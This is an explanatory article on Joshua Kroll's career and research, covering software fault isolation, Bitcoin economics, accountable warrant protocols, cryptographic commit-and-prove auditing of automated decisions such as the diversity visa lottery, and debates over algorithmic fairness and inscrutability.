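# Joshua A. Kroll: a career from computer security at Princeton to AI governance at the Naval Postgraduate School

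## Princeton: security, Bitcoin and secret warrants, up to 2014

Joshua A. Kroll is a computer scientist who studies accountability, or how to make someone answer, on evidence and with consequences, for what a computer system did. Kroll is an assistant professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, the US Navy's graduate university in Monterey, California. Kroll previously earned a doctorate at Princeton, spent two years at the web security company Cloudflare and held a postdoctoral post at the University of California, Berkeley.

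Kroll earned a bachelor's degree in physics and mathematics at Harvard College, according to a conference biography, Underline's *Joshua Kroll*. At Princeton, he received a Graduate Research Fellowship from the National Science Foundation in 2011. His adviser was Edward Felten, according to the thesis defence notice, Gotsis (2015), *Joshua Kroll will present his FPO, "Accountable Algorithms"* (an FPO is Princeton's final public oral examination). Felten led the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, where engineers, social scientists and lawyers study how digital technology affects public life and try to bring technical findings to policymakers. Kroll's early papers range from compiler proofs to digital money, and only some concern accountability.

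### Containing untrusted code

The most mathematical of these papers starts from the problem that a browser loading a plug-in, or an operating system loading a driver, runs somebody else's code next to its own data. Software fault isolation deals with this by rewriting the foreign code before it runs, without having to determine whether that code is malicious or buggy. Before each instruction that writes to memory (and, in some versions, each one that reads it), the rewriter inserts instructions that force the address into a region set aside for the foreign code. If that region holds every address beginning with 2A, for example, the inserted instructions set the leading digits of each address to 2A, which leaves addresses already in the region unchanged and moves all others into it.

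In the traditional scheme, a small trusted program called the verifier checks the rewritten code before it loads. Each type of processor needs its own verifier, and mistakes in verifiers have caused security holes. Kroll, Stewart and Appel removed the verifier in *Portable Software Fault Isolation* (2014). They did the rewriting in Cminor, an intermediate language inside CompCert, a C compiler with a formal proof that it preserves the behaviour of safe programs. Cminor does not depend on the processor, so the same transformation works for PowerPC, ARM and 32-bit x86 chips.

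The move ruled out the trick with leading digits. A memory location in Cminor is a block and an offset within that block, not a number, because later stages of the compiler must be able to rearrange memory. Kroll and the two co-authors therefore made the whole permitted region a single block. Their transformation moves heap memory into that block, along with any local variable that a pointer can reach, and forces every pointer access to fall within it.

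They wrote the prototype in Coq, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. The machine-checked guarantee is a theorem that, at the Cminor level, no possible run of any transformed program reads or writes outside the permitted regions. Tests, by contrast, can check only a sample of runs. Kroll and colleagues made clear that the proof was still incomplete in 2014. They had not yet proved in Coq that the transformation leaves already safe programs unchanged, nor finished the machine-checked proof for the final assembly code. A later paper by other researchers, *Compiling Sandboxes*, describes an efficient, machine-checked implementation of the same idea in CompCert.

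That year Kroll also helped audit the Safeplug, a $49 box sold with the promise of "complete security and anonymity online". It sent a household's web traffic through Tor, a network that uses a chain of relays to hide the traffic's origin from websites. Edmundson, Simpson and colleagues, in *Security Audit of Safeplug "Tor in a Box"* (2014), found that the box did use Tor as advertised, but its settings page required no password. Anyone on the home network could turn Tor off, and so could any website that a member of the household visited. The auditors wrote the website attack in under 20 lines of JavaScript, and it took about 0.8 seconds to send the forged command to every address in the two most common home network ranges. An attacker could also exempt a single site from Tor, which the user would be much less likely to notice.

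Even with the settings intact, people using the box still browsed with their ordinary browser, which had tracking cookies and a recognisable configuration. The free Tor Browser Bundle accepted no third-party cookies in a crawl of 100 popular sites, and the audit concluded there was little reason to buy the box.

### Bitcoin's rules and who enforces them

*The Economics of Bitcoin Mining, or Bitcoin in the Presence of Adversaries* (Kroll, Davey and Felten, 2013) argues that Bitcoin's technical rules "exist only as words on paper" and that people follow them as far as their incentives go. Anyone can use cryptography to detect a transaction without a valid signature, but the rule against such transactions holds only if people ignore them. This contradicted Bitcoin's admirers, who tended to describe the currency as a system in which mathematics enforces the rules, much as rewriting a program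 can make it unable to break a rule.

Their argument is based on a model of mining, in which miners compete to solve a puzzle by trial and error. The winner adds the next block of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and collects new coins. Suppose a miner spends C dollars per second to make P guesses per second, a solution takes G guesses on average, and a block is worth V dollars. The miner's expected income is PV/G dollars per second, so mining is profitable as long as PV/G is greater than C. The software adjusts the puzzle's difficulty to keep the network's output at R blocks per second, so new miners raise G for everybody. They keep joining until total spending on mining equals the total reward, RV dollars per second. In spring 2013, with 3,600 new bitcoins a day and a price near $130, that comes to about $468,000 a day.

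Miners also choose where in the ledger to add a block, since the ledger can fork into branches. The official rule is to extend the longest branch. The paper shows that this rule is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no single miner gains by breaking it if everyone else follows it. But the same is true of infinitely many other rules. The proof requires only that, once a new block appears at the point a strategy was trying to extend, the strategy moves on to that block. The paper suggests that miners settled on the longest branch because the original software used that rule.

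This proof has a gap. Miners in the model can only choose a branch; they cannot hold back a finished block. Later in 2013, other researchers showed that a group of miners could earn more than its fair share by holding blocks back.

The model also covers an attacker who wants to destroy the currency, such as a government trying to close an illegal market. Kroll and his co-authors named this the Goldfinger attack, after the film villain who plans to spoil the gold in Fort Knox. Let A be what the attacker gains from destroying Bitcoin and B what Bitcoin is worth to its holders. The attacker must outspend the honest miners, so the currency survives only if the mining reward is at least A, and holders will pay that much only if A is less than B. If holders do not know A, and think it equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum M, their best choice is to pay M when M is below B/2.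 Otherwise they should pay B/2, and the currency survives with probability B/(2M). An attacker with a convincing bluff could then destroy the currency without spending anything.

Kroll and colleagues cited a 2013 software failure as evidence that people govern Bitcoin. On March 11, a bug made version 0.7 of the software reject a valid block that version 0.8 accepted, and the ledger split in two. Miners agreed to abandon the longer branch, and some went back to the older version. Those who had earned rewards on the abandoned branch lost them. Kroll and colleagues concluded that Bitcoin needs governance and that its lead developers already provide some. They also concluded that regulators could put pressure on those developers, but only to a limited extent, because users can copy the software and continue under other rules.

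Mixcoin, a design for a more trustworthy mixing service, builds on this view of rules. The *Joshua A. Kroll* page in the dblp bibliography dates it to 2014 and lists six authors: Joseph Bonneau, Arvind Narayanan, Andrew Miller, Jeremy Clark, Kroll and Felten. Bitcoin's ledger is public, so anyone can follow coins from address to address. A mixing service breaks the trail by taking coins from many customers and paying each of them back with coins from the others, but it can also keep the money.

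Mixcoin lets customers prove that a mixing service kept their coins, though it cannot prevent the theft. The customer proposes an amount, a deadline for paying in, a later deadline for paying out and a payout address. The service adds the address where it will receive the coins and signs the whole document with its long-term key. The customer receives this signed warranty before sending any coins. If the payout never comes, the customer publishes the warranty, and anyone can check the signature, find the customer's payment in the ledger and see that no matching payout followed. An honest service has little to fear from false complaints, since the ledger would show that it paid.

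A mixing service that steals coins loses its reputation and future fees, so the scheme works best against a service that hopes to stay in business. The customer does not get the coins back, and has to reveal the link that the mixing was meant to hide in order to complain. The service also still knows whose coins went where.

The same six authors then surveyed the whole field in Bonneau, Miller and colleagues, *SoK: Research Perspectives and Challenges for Bitcoin and Cryptocurrencies* (2015). They observed that Bitcoin had come to be worth billions of dollars after only cursory analysis of its design. The survey compares proposed changes to that design, including ways to make payments harder to trace.

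### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Mixcoin relied on a public ledger, but government surveillance orders are secret, sometimes for good reason, so a trail of evidence about them has to stay unreadable for a time. Two cryptographic tools make this possible, and Kroll later applied both in his dissertation to automated decisions such as the US diversity visa lottery.

A cryptographic commitment is a short published value that fixes a secret file without revealing it. Suppose Ana wants to show next month that she predicted an election result today, and does not want to tell anyone now. She takes the winner's name m and a long random number r, and publishes

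c = H(m, r)

where H is a hash function, a standard procedure that turns any file into a short string and that nobody knows how to run backwards. After the election she reveals m and r, and anyone can recompute c. The number r is the opening key. Without it, Ben could simply hash each candidate's name and see which one matched; with it, c tells him nothing useful, and cryptographers call the commitment hiding. It is also binding: to change her prediction, Ana would have to find another name and number that give the same c, and no one knows a feasible way to do that.

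A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Shafi Goldwasser and other researchers first developed such proofs in the 1980s, according to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. For example, Ana has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and Ben, who is colour-blind, doubts that they differ. Ben puts the balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ana then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and she would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row. After twenty correct answers, Ben is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

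The tools work well together. For example, Ana can commit to her salary and then prove in zero knowledge that the committed figure is above some threshold, without opening the commitment.

### Warrants that leave a trail

In 2014 the White House planned to leave Americans' phone records with the phone companies and let the National Security Agency (NSA) get them only with a warrant from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. A week after the press reported the plan, Felten used Princeton CITP's *Secure protocols for accountable warrant execution* to announce a draft paper on how to run such a scheme. He and Kroll had written the paper with Dan Boneh, a cryptographer at Stanford.

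The protocols involve a data source, such as a phone company, that holds the records; an investigator, such as the NSA, that wants to see one; and a court, or anyone else with the power to authorise access, that decides whether to allow it. When the court approves a request, it publishes a sealed version of the order, which commits the court to the record the order covers. The cryptography prevents the investigator from reading the record until the court has authorised access and published the sealed order. The data source need not find out which record the investigator opened. If someone later challenges the order, the court unseals it.

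| Party | Before unsealing | After unsealing |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Knows which record the order covers | No change |
| Investigator | Knows which record, and can read it once the sealed order is public | No change |
| Data source | Need not know which record the investigator read | Sees which record the order covered |
| Public | Sees only the sealed order | Sees which record the order covered |

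So an investigator without an order gets no data. An unjustified court order does work at first, but the court has already published a commitment that will expose the order if anyone challenges it. Kroll, Felten and Boneh implemented one of their more advanced protocols and released the code they used to measure it. Felten reported that the protocol was "reasonably fast even for data sets of national scope."

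Of these early papers, only Mixcoin and the warrant protocols describe systems designed to produce evidence of misconduct, either in addition to preventing it or instead. Software fault isolation only prevents it. The Safeplug audit exposed a false promise, but through ordinary investigation, and the mining paper explains why rules fail without offering a way to catch whoever breaks them. This grouping is an interpretation informed by Kroll's later work; in 2014 the papers may have looked like separate projects.

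### Objections and later protocols

Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, replied under Felten's announcement. He wrote that such systems might make agencies obey the courts, but that once the state labels a whistleblower a criminal, it has grounds for a warrant to search the database, wherever it is kept. He proposed anonymous communication as the remedy. His objection is sound within limits, because the protocols check that an order exists, but not whether the law behind it is just or whether anyone should keep the records at all.

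Another commenter asked how defence lawyers would get to see the warrant and the affidavits behind it. Unsealing the order would let them see the warrant but not the affidavits, which contain the reasons for the search. As Felten described it, the sealed order specifies only which record the court opened up, so a court would have to commit to its reasons separately.

Another difficulty with "if challenged later" is that someone has to make the challenge. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) drew on the complaints of Stephen Smith, a US federal magistrate judge. Courts forget sealed orders, so temporary seals become permanent. Targets do not learn of the surveillance and so cannot appeal, and companies would rather comply than pay for a legal fight. A data source that cannot see which record an order covers is in an even weaker position to object.

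Frankle and the other MIT researchers designed their system around these problems. Judges, police and companies post commitments to a public ledger that allows additions but no deletions, and courts can post the date on which a seal expires. Zero-knowledge proofs show that a request to a company matches the judge's order. Secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data, produces statistics such as how many judges ordered data from Google more than ten times. Tests indicated that the methods could handle a federal judiciary of about 900 judges. Frankle and colleagues described the access control in the 2014 protocols as a separate problem from their own. They noted that much of the earlier system's audit log is encrypted under a secret escrow key, whereas they wanted to give the public controlled amounts of information.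 Goldwasser and Sunoo Park had already gone further in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, which uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to check secret records against rules that are themselves secret.

The 2014 protocols are for investigators who can already name their target. Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), a group at Yale and the Swiss university EPFL, designed protocols for finding people whom investigators cannot yet name, such as anyone who was near several crime scenes at the relevant times. These protocols, described in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, compare encrypted lists and decrypt only the entries that match. In the group's experiments, a search through 150,000 encrypted records finished within ten minutes.

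Two of the authors, Feigenbaum and Ford, later answered critics of this line of research in *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols*. They responded to the charge that cryptographers should not help with surveillance at all by arguing that agencies will watch every large network anyway. They found it harder to dismiss the worry that officials would read a narrow result as proof that mass surveillance can be harmless, or that private access to call records would weaken the case for networks that never create such records. They called these concerns reasonable but still thought the research was worth doing.

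No log can guarantee that it is complete, and the MIT group conceded that technology alone cannot force officials to record what they actually do. The older design, the 2014 protocols, has an advantage here because the investigator cannot read the data until the court has published the sealed order. An investigator who skips the log therefore goes without the data, unless the company hands it over by some other route.

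## The dissertation, Cloudflare and "Accountable Algorithms", 2015 to 2017

In his dissertation, Kroll applied the cryptography of the warrant protocols to automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or shapes decisions about people, along with its rules and data. He defended it at Princeton on August 21, 2015. According to the defence notice, his committee included Felten and two other earlier co-authors, Andrew Appel from the fault isolation project and Arvind Narayanan from Mixcoin. The other members were Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University and Nicholas Feamster.

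Felten had already used the title "Accountable Algorithms" on his blog. In a passage that the P2P Foundation reprints, he called a public algorithm accountable if "a skeptical member of the public" could check afterwards that a particular run gave the correct output.

Computer scientists usually want an exact specification of what a program should do, so that they can prove or enforce it. Laws rarely provide one. Legislators often leave them vague because they cannot agree on the details, and courts work out the meaning later, case by case. In *Accountable Algorithms*, the abstract of a talk on this research, Kroll therefore proposed using cryptography to prove whatever can be proved immediately, and to preserve evidence for the people who will judge the rest.

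### Two years at Cloudflare

There is little public record of Kroll's time at Cloudflare. The biography for a later talk, Kroll's *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, mentions two years of work there on cryptography and internet security but gives no dates. A November 2016 draft of the law review article, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), *Accountable Algorithms*, lists him as a system engineer at the company, while the version published in 2017 mentions only Princeton. An award announcement, Future of Privacy Forum's *This Year's Five Must-Read Privacy Papers*, describes him as an engineer on Cloudflare's security team. These sources are consistent with a stay from about 2015 to 2017, but those dates are an inference.

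In *A container identity bootstrapping tool*, a post on Cloudflare's blog, Sullivan credits Kroll, Daniel Dao and Ben Burkert with creating PAL, a program for delivering secrets to the company's services. Cloudflare staff presented PAL at a security conference in Las Vegas in 2016, according to InfoconDB's *PAL is your pal* (2016).

Cloudflare ran many services in containers, which are packages that hold a program and the other software it needs. A service also needs secrets such as passwords and encryption keys, and anyone who can open a container can read any secrets stored in it. Twitter's video service Vine once left its source code and its keys to other services in a public repository of containers. A company can keep the secrets on a central server instead, but then each container needs a secret to prove its identity to the server.

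PAL avoids this by putting only encrypted secrets in the container. When the container starts, a small program inside it sends them to a second program on the host machine. That program uses the operating system to identify the calling process, traces the process to its container and looks up the container's labels. If the labels permit access, it decrypts the secrets and returns them. For the most valuable secrets, several people must approve decryption in advance, and they can limit the approval by time or number of uses. The name comes from "permissive action link", a lock on nuclear weapons. Like the warrant protocols, PAL requires prior authorisation for access, but it gives outsiders no evidence of who read what.

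### From thesis to law review

The article appeared in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review* in 2017, with the same title as the dissertation and six co-authors. Felten was a computer scientist, like Kroll, and Joel Reidenberg was a law professor at Fordham. Solon Barocas, then a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton, had already written with Andrew Selbst about how data mining can discriminate, and the article adapts their taxonomy. Joanna Huey was associate director of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. David Robinson and Harlan Yu were principals at Upturn, a technology policy group, and had studied how police use data.

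*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) credits the dissertation with the cryptographic approach and takes a goal for it from the law. In 1894 the Supreme Court held that a litigant had received due process because general rules, rather than laws aimed at her individually, had determined her rights. The article calls the corresponding property of a computer system procedural regularity, which means that an authority makes its decisions under an announced set of rules and applies them consistently in each case.

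The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, gave the article one of its five Privacy Papers for Policymakers awards before the law review had published it. The forum's *Privacy Papers 2016* reports a record number of nominations. Fordham Law News named Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Joe Barton and Diana DeGette as co-hosts of the ceremony on January 11, 2017. The forum's own pages call it both the 2016 and the 2017 award. The judges looked for relevance to policymakers, so the prize is little evidence of whether the cryptography would work at scale.

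### Why publishing the code is not enough

Kroll and colleagues argued that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient to make automated decisions accountable. They were responding to twenty years of legal scholarship that called for more transparency in these decisions, which publishing the code was the obvious way to provide.

Disclosure is unnecessary if an authority can produce other convincing evidence, and there are often good reasons for secrecy. A tax agency that published the signs of fraud it looks for would help evaders avoid them. A lender cannot publish its applicants' finances.

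Disclosing source code is insufficient partly because experts miss things when they read it. Heartbleed, a security flaw that affected most internet users, remained for two years in software that anyone could inspect. Commercial tools designed to find that type of error missed it too. Analysis of code also has a theoretical limit, because Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given nontrivial property. Proofs about particular programs are still possible, especially when their authors wrote them with a proof in mind, as Kroll had done with fault isolation.

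Even a reader who understood the code perfectly would not know whether it was the code that ran. Some US election officials have used updated voting software instead of the version regulators certified. With machine learning, the source code shows how the system learns but not the rule it has learned. Some systems also revise their rule after every decision, so any published copy is immediately out of date. A lottery's code may be fair, but reading it does not show whether the operator ran it once or ran it a thousand times and kept the result he liked.

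An auditor can instead treat the system as a black box, submitting inputs and comparing the outputs. For example, she might send a lender the same application twice and change only the applicant's gender. But a form with just 30 yes-or-no questions has more than a billion possible sets of answers, and testing one set may not reveal how the system treats another that differs slightly. Audits are also a poor way to find causes. Kroll and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing a user's gender changed the advertisements the user saw, but the experimenters could not identify the mechanism.

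They objected to relying on either method for systems that nobody had designed for review, but they did not reject the methods themselves. In *Accountable Algorithms*, a summary for a conference at Yale, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) wrote that black-box tests over a broad set of inputs can expose some kinds of discrimination.

### Commit, prove, publish

Suppose a tax agency uses a secret rule p to choose which returns to audit. Before anyone files a return, it publishes A, a cryptographic commitment to p, in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal. When a return x comes in, the agency applies the rule and gets a decision y. It publishes B, a commitment to x, and C, a commitment to y. It then adds a zero-knowledge proof of this statement:

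The p, x and y inside A, B and C satisfy y = p(x).

Anyone can check the proof without learning the rule, the return or the decision. The agency can also give the taxpayer the opening keys to B and C, so she can confirm that it used her real return and recorded the decision she received.

Every proof refers to the same A, so the agency cannot secretly apply a harsher rule to one person. The agency also had to fix A before it saw the returns, which makes it harder to tailor the rule to somebody's figures. The resulting log is more trustworthy than an ordinary one, which the operator can rewrite.

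If a taxpayer sues, the court can order the agency to open the commitments. The agency then gives the court p, x, y and the opening keys, and the court checks that they match A, B and C. Without the zero-knowledge proof, an agency could publish a meaningless string as its commitment and admit years later that it could not open it. A court might then infer that the missing file was unfavorable to the agency, as US courts may when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence. The proof exposes a fake commitment immediately, because the agency cannot produce a valid proof without knowing what the commitments contain.

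A dishonest agency could still write an enemy's name into p before publishing A. The basic proof would not reveal this, because the agency would be applying one rule to everybody. To catch it, a court has to open A, or the agency has to prove something more about the rule. The same method works for any property that a second program can check. For instance, let x′ be a loan application identical to x except for the applicant's gender. A lender can prove that p(x) = p(x′), which means that changing the gender would not have changed the decision. The lender could still be using job tenure or some other stand-in for gender.

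### Random seeds and the visa lottery

Random choices complicate the proof, because a program that draws fresh random numbers gives a different result on each run. Kroll and colleagues have the program compute all its random choices from a small recorded value called a random seed. Anyone with the seed can then repeat the run exactly.

Whoever picks the seed picks the result, however. If an official's cousin has a 1 percent chance of winning a lottery, and the official can try 500 seeds in secret, the chance that the cousin wins at least once is over 99 percent. A computer can do that in moments. One remedy is to combine values from parties who do not trust each other:

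s = H(r, q, d)

where H is a hash function, r is a secret number that the agency committed to earlier, q is a public random value and d identifies the applicant. The agency cannot adjust r after seeing q, and whoever produces q does not know r. The agency also has to fix the order in which it takes decisions, or it could shop for good results by rearranging the applicants.

The public value needs a source that people trust, and such a source is hard to find. The US standards agency NIST publishes random numbers every few minutes, but it lost some trust after evidence emerged that the National Security Agency had put a back door in one of its standards for random number generators. Drawing balls from a drum can also be unfair, as in the 1969 draft lottery, which favoured some birth months over others. "Accountable Algorithms" therefore suggests mixing several sources.

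Its main example is the US diversity visa lottery, which offers 50,000 visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants. The State Department groups applicants into six regions by country of birth and puts each region's applicants in random order. A formula determines how many applicants from the top of each list go on to screening.

Programming errors and lax management spoiled the 2012 lottery. Most of the people first selected had applied in the first two days of the entry period, so the department had to cancel the results and draw again. Some applicants suspected favouritism. A winner could face reprisals from people who believed the visa was a reward for secretly helping the United States.

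Publishing the software and the data would not have settled these doubts. The software took its random numbers from the operating system, so nobody could repeat the draw, and applicants did not want the public to know they had applied. If the department had published record numbers in place of names, an official could have waited for the draw and then assigned the winning numbers to friends.

The redesign would work roughly as follows:

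1. Well before the draw, the department publishes commitments to its source code and to a random value of its own.
2. It publishes a commitment to each application.
3. A public ceremony, or a group of non-governmental organisations, produces another random value, and the software combines it with the department's value and the details of each application.
4. The department announces the winners and proves in zero knowledge that the committed software, run on the committed applications, selects them.
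5. An oversight body inspects the source code to check that it follows the statute.

An applicant who loses can then be confident that the department ran the announced procedure on his application, and a winner can show suspicious neighbours that she won by chance.

The proof covers whatever applications the department entered, including any it invented. If an invented applicant wins, an official can give the place to anybody. Kroll and colleagues concede that proving there are no such entries is "technically nontrivial" and refer readers to research on verifiable elections. Omissions are easier to catch, since the department could give each applicant a receipt to look up in the published list. The article leaves out the full technical analysis, so the redesign is an untested sketch.

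### Objections

Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that a rule can be consistent and still be bad, and their figures on New York's stop-and-frisk programme illustrate this. From 2004 to 2012, 83 percent of the stops were of black or Hispanic people and 10 percent were of white people, in a city that was 52 percent black or Hispanic and 33 percent white. Relative to population, police stopped black and Hispanic people about five times as often as white people. A model that learned from these records could send officers back to the same groups, even though each decision would come with a valid proof that it followed the model's rule.

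The proof also does not show that the input is accurate. If a credit file wrongly records a default, a lender can commit to that file and correctly prove that its rule rejects the applicant.

According to the article, the methods can also be inefficient for some applications, and policymakers have to weigh the cost of each level of accountability. Someone must then read the evidence and act on it. Kroll later argued that the logs give designers a strong incentive to respect human values, because they make departures from those values "apparent and undeniable". This is plausible where a regulator is watching and the log would show the departure.

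Pauline Kim, a law professor, wrote a reply to "Accountable Algorithms" for the law review's online edition in 2017. She argued that bias often comes from society rather than the code, so careful design cannot guarantee an unbiased algorithm, and people have to audit the results. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Scholarship Research Reporter* (2017) had earlier listed her article on hiring algorithms alongside "Accountable Algorithms".

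Part of the dispute was about *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. New Haven had thrown out a promotion test for firefighters because minority candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates, and the Court ruled against the city. Kroll and colleagues took this as a warning that an agency may be unable to correct biased results afterwards, so it is safer to design against bias from the start. Kim replied that the law still allows an employer to audit an algorithm and change it for future decisions. She seems to be right about future decisions, since the Court was concerned with candidates who had already taken the test. Audits also have the advantage that outsiders can often run them without permission, whereas the commit-and-prove protocol works only if the operator builds it in.

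### Zero-knowledge auditing since then

Later researchers have worked on several of these gaps. Kroll and his co-authors relied on newspapers or the *Federal Register* to show when an agency had made a commitment. Goldwasser and Park's *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* uses a blockchain instead, so that officials cannot back-date a record. Other cryptographers have worked on inputs, and proof systems from 2024 and 2026 can show that a hidden document contains a certain pattern or follows a certain format. Combined with a bank's digital signature, such a proof could show that an income figure came from a real bank statement, though not that the bank's figure was correct.

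Kroll also described how to extend the protocol to machine learning. A developer might prove that a model was trained on particular data, ignores a sensitive input or satisfies a chosen measure of fairness. With a language model, A would fix the numbers the model learned in training, B the user's prompt and C the answer. A company could then prove, without releasing the model, that its customers get the same one an outside evaluator tested.

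The main obstacle is still the amount of computation required, because the proof has to cover every arithmetic step in the model. By 2024, cryptographers could prove a single pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes. In 2025, another group brought the time for GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019, below half a minute. The largest commercial models are many times bigger than either, and in 2026 zero-knowledge auditing of AI is still mostly a research subject.

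## Berkeley: fairness and the claim that algorithms cannot be understood, to 2019

While at Berkeley, Kroll gave the talk *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, which extended the audit log from "Accountable Algorithms" to machine learning. Suppose a lender wants to prove which data its model learned from. It publishes commitments to its training data D, its learning program T, a random seed s and the finished model m. It can then prove in zero knowledge that

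m = T(D, s)

which means that running that program on those data produces that model. If a court later opens D and finds records the lender had no right to use, the lender cannot say that it trained the model on a different file.

Kroll was a postdoctoral research scholar at Berkeley's School of Information from the 2017–18 academic year until 2019, according to his publications. Two papers from November 2019 list different affiliations for him, one Berkeley and the other the Naval Postgraduate School. His co-authors in these years included Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at the School of Information, Nitin Kohli, Richmond Wong and Paul Laskowski.

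He also "helped to create" the conference now called ACM FAccT, according to the Underline biography. It grew out of several workshops, including one on machine learning scheduled for December 2014, which Hardt and Barocas announced in *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*. The first full conference, then called FAT*, was held at New York University's law school on February 23 and 24, 2018. The press release, ACM FAccT (2018), listed 17 peer-reviewed papers, six tutorials and more than 450 expected attendees, and named Kroll as one of two press contacts. Solon Barocas, a co-author of "Accountable Algorithms", was general chair. Kroll was one of 46 members of the programme committee and chaired the first session of papers.

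*Four Years of FAccT* (2022) noted that scholars credited the conference's community with bringing disciplines together and raising awareness of the social and legal implications of technical work. Some members also warned of troubling trends in its research.

### One word, several meanings

A developer could use the audit log to prove that a model meets a chosen statistical measure of fairness, but Kroll did not want to build on any single measure. In the talk he argued that such measures can leave out some of the people affected, conflict with one another, or miss what people mean by fairness. Rules that promote fairness also tend to prohibit particular practices without defining fairness in full. He therefore started with accountability, which gives people evidence of what a system did while they argue over whether it was fair.

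The standard example of conflicting measures is COMPAS, a tool that scores arrestees on their risk of re-arrest. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) uses it as a case study. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida. It found that among people who were not arrested again within two years, the tool had rated black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score meant the same risk whatever a person's race.

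Both could be right about the numbers. If police arrest one group more often than another, an imperfect tool cannot satisfy both demands. Invented figures show why:

| | Group A (100 people) | Group B (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high-risk | 50, of whom police re-arrest 30 | 25, of whom police re-arrest 15 |
| Rated low-risk | 50, of whom police re-arrest 10 | 75, of whom police re-arrest 15 |
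| Not re-arrested | 60 | 70 |
| Not re-arrested, but rated high-risk | 20 (33 percent of 60) | 10 (14 percent of 70) |

In both groups, people rated high-risk have a 60 percent chance of re-arrest, and people rated low-risk have a 20 percent chance. But among people who are not re-arrested, those in group A are more than twice as likely to have been rated high-risk. To equalise the last row, the same rating would have to correspond to different chances of re-arrest in the two groups. A county could use an audit log to prove that it had followed either standard, but somebody would still have to choose which one to follow.

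Mulligan and her co-authors thought that much of the disagreement came from using the word "fairness" for different things. At the 2018 conference, Kroll, Kohli and Renata Barreto had given a tutorial on a shared vocabulary, according to ACM FAccT's *Friday, February 23 Livestream*. For the paper, the four authors reviewed writing on fairness in their own fields, including computer science, statistics and law, and then in philosophy.

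They found that lawyers ask whether someone has broken a specific prohibition, such as the ban on refusing credit because of marital status, or whether a person had a proper chance to contest a decision. Social scientists look at power and institutions. Many of them see race as something society constructs, so deleting the "race" column from a dataset does not remove race from the data. Philosophers ask what morality or justice requires, and disagree about whether that depends on character, duties, consequences or agreement.

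Mathematicians and computer scientists define fairness for a particular task. A division of a cake is envy-free, for example, if nobody prefers somebody else's slice. Such definitions can permit odd results. Demographic parity requires a system to accept the same share of each group. If a model assesses men and accepts 80 percent of them, its operator could comply by accepting 80 percent of women at random, without assessing them.

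Even the word "algorithm" meant different things to different people. The computer scientist Donald Knuth defined it as a finite procedure with exact steps, while the communications scholar Christian Sandvig used it for the whole process of people using a computer to do something. So when critics call an algorithm unfair, one may mean a score and another may mean the court that relies on it.

Mulligan and colleagues drew up questions for people to ask each other about fairness, rather than choosing one definition. The questions included what fairness is for, whom it protects, who has to provide it and where the system's boundary lies. Asking about the boundary draws attention to how courts use a score, which ProPublica and Northpointe had both neglected. A score does less harm if a court uses it to release low-risk people automatically than if the court uses it to detain high-risk people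 without a hearing. The sociologist Angèle Christin had also found probation officers adjusting the inputs until they got the score they thought a defendant deserved, and a fair formula would not make that process fair.

The questions do sort the positions in the COMPAS dispute, but those positions were already well known, and the people who applied the questions had also written them. A harder test would be to use the questions before a dispute begins. One of the authors hoped to do so in California, where the legislature had funded risk assessment pilots in 16 counties.

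### "The Fallacy of Inscrutability"

Kroll's preference for accountability assumes that people can find out why a system behaved as it did. Many critics and some engineers called machine learning systems black boxes, and some concluded that nobody should use them for important decisions. Kroll (2018) replied in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that no system is wholly inscrutable.

Kroll starts with a system's purpose. People build it to do a job, and at some point somebody decides that it does the job well enough. Others can examine the reasons for that decision even if they cannot follow the system's arithmetic. Kroll calls it a category error to blame the system's complexity, because doing so shifts responsibility away from the people who chose to use it.

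Evidence about those reasons can come from the design, an approach Kroll calls intensional understanding. In logic, an intensional definition gives a rule ("positive even numbers below ten"), while an extensional one lists the members (2, 4, 6 and 8). Aircraft engineers, for example, might require that a pilot's control always moves the matching surface on the wing, and so fit several actuators in case one fails. An investigator of software would likewise ask who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and how they tested the result. Kroll conceded that poorly documented development is "remarkably common". He partly blamed agile development, a popular way of building software in short cycles, which he thought discourages teams from considering the wider consequences of their work.

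Outsiders rarely see design records, so they also need extensional understanding, which comes from measuring inputs, outputs and outcomes. Kroll again uses COMPAS as his example. Its formula was a trade secret, but ProPublica could compare scores with later arrests and find a previously unreported disparity. Kroll adds that because of the wrong ratings, black arrestees more often have to post bail they should not owe, and then find it harder to mount a defence.

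If both kinds of evidence are normally available, then a system is opaque because someone withheld the evidence or never collected it. Advertising companies often cannot explain why a person saw a particular advertisement, but they measure clicks carefully because clicks earn money. Kroll regards the missing explanation as a design choice. He adds that a system can stay opaque even when the data are available, because the authorities fail to act on them. This stretches the meaning of "opaque", and "unaccountable" would be a more accurate word for a system whose faults are on record.

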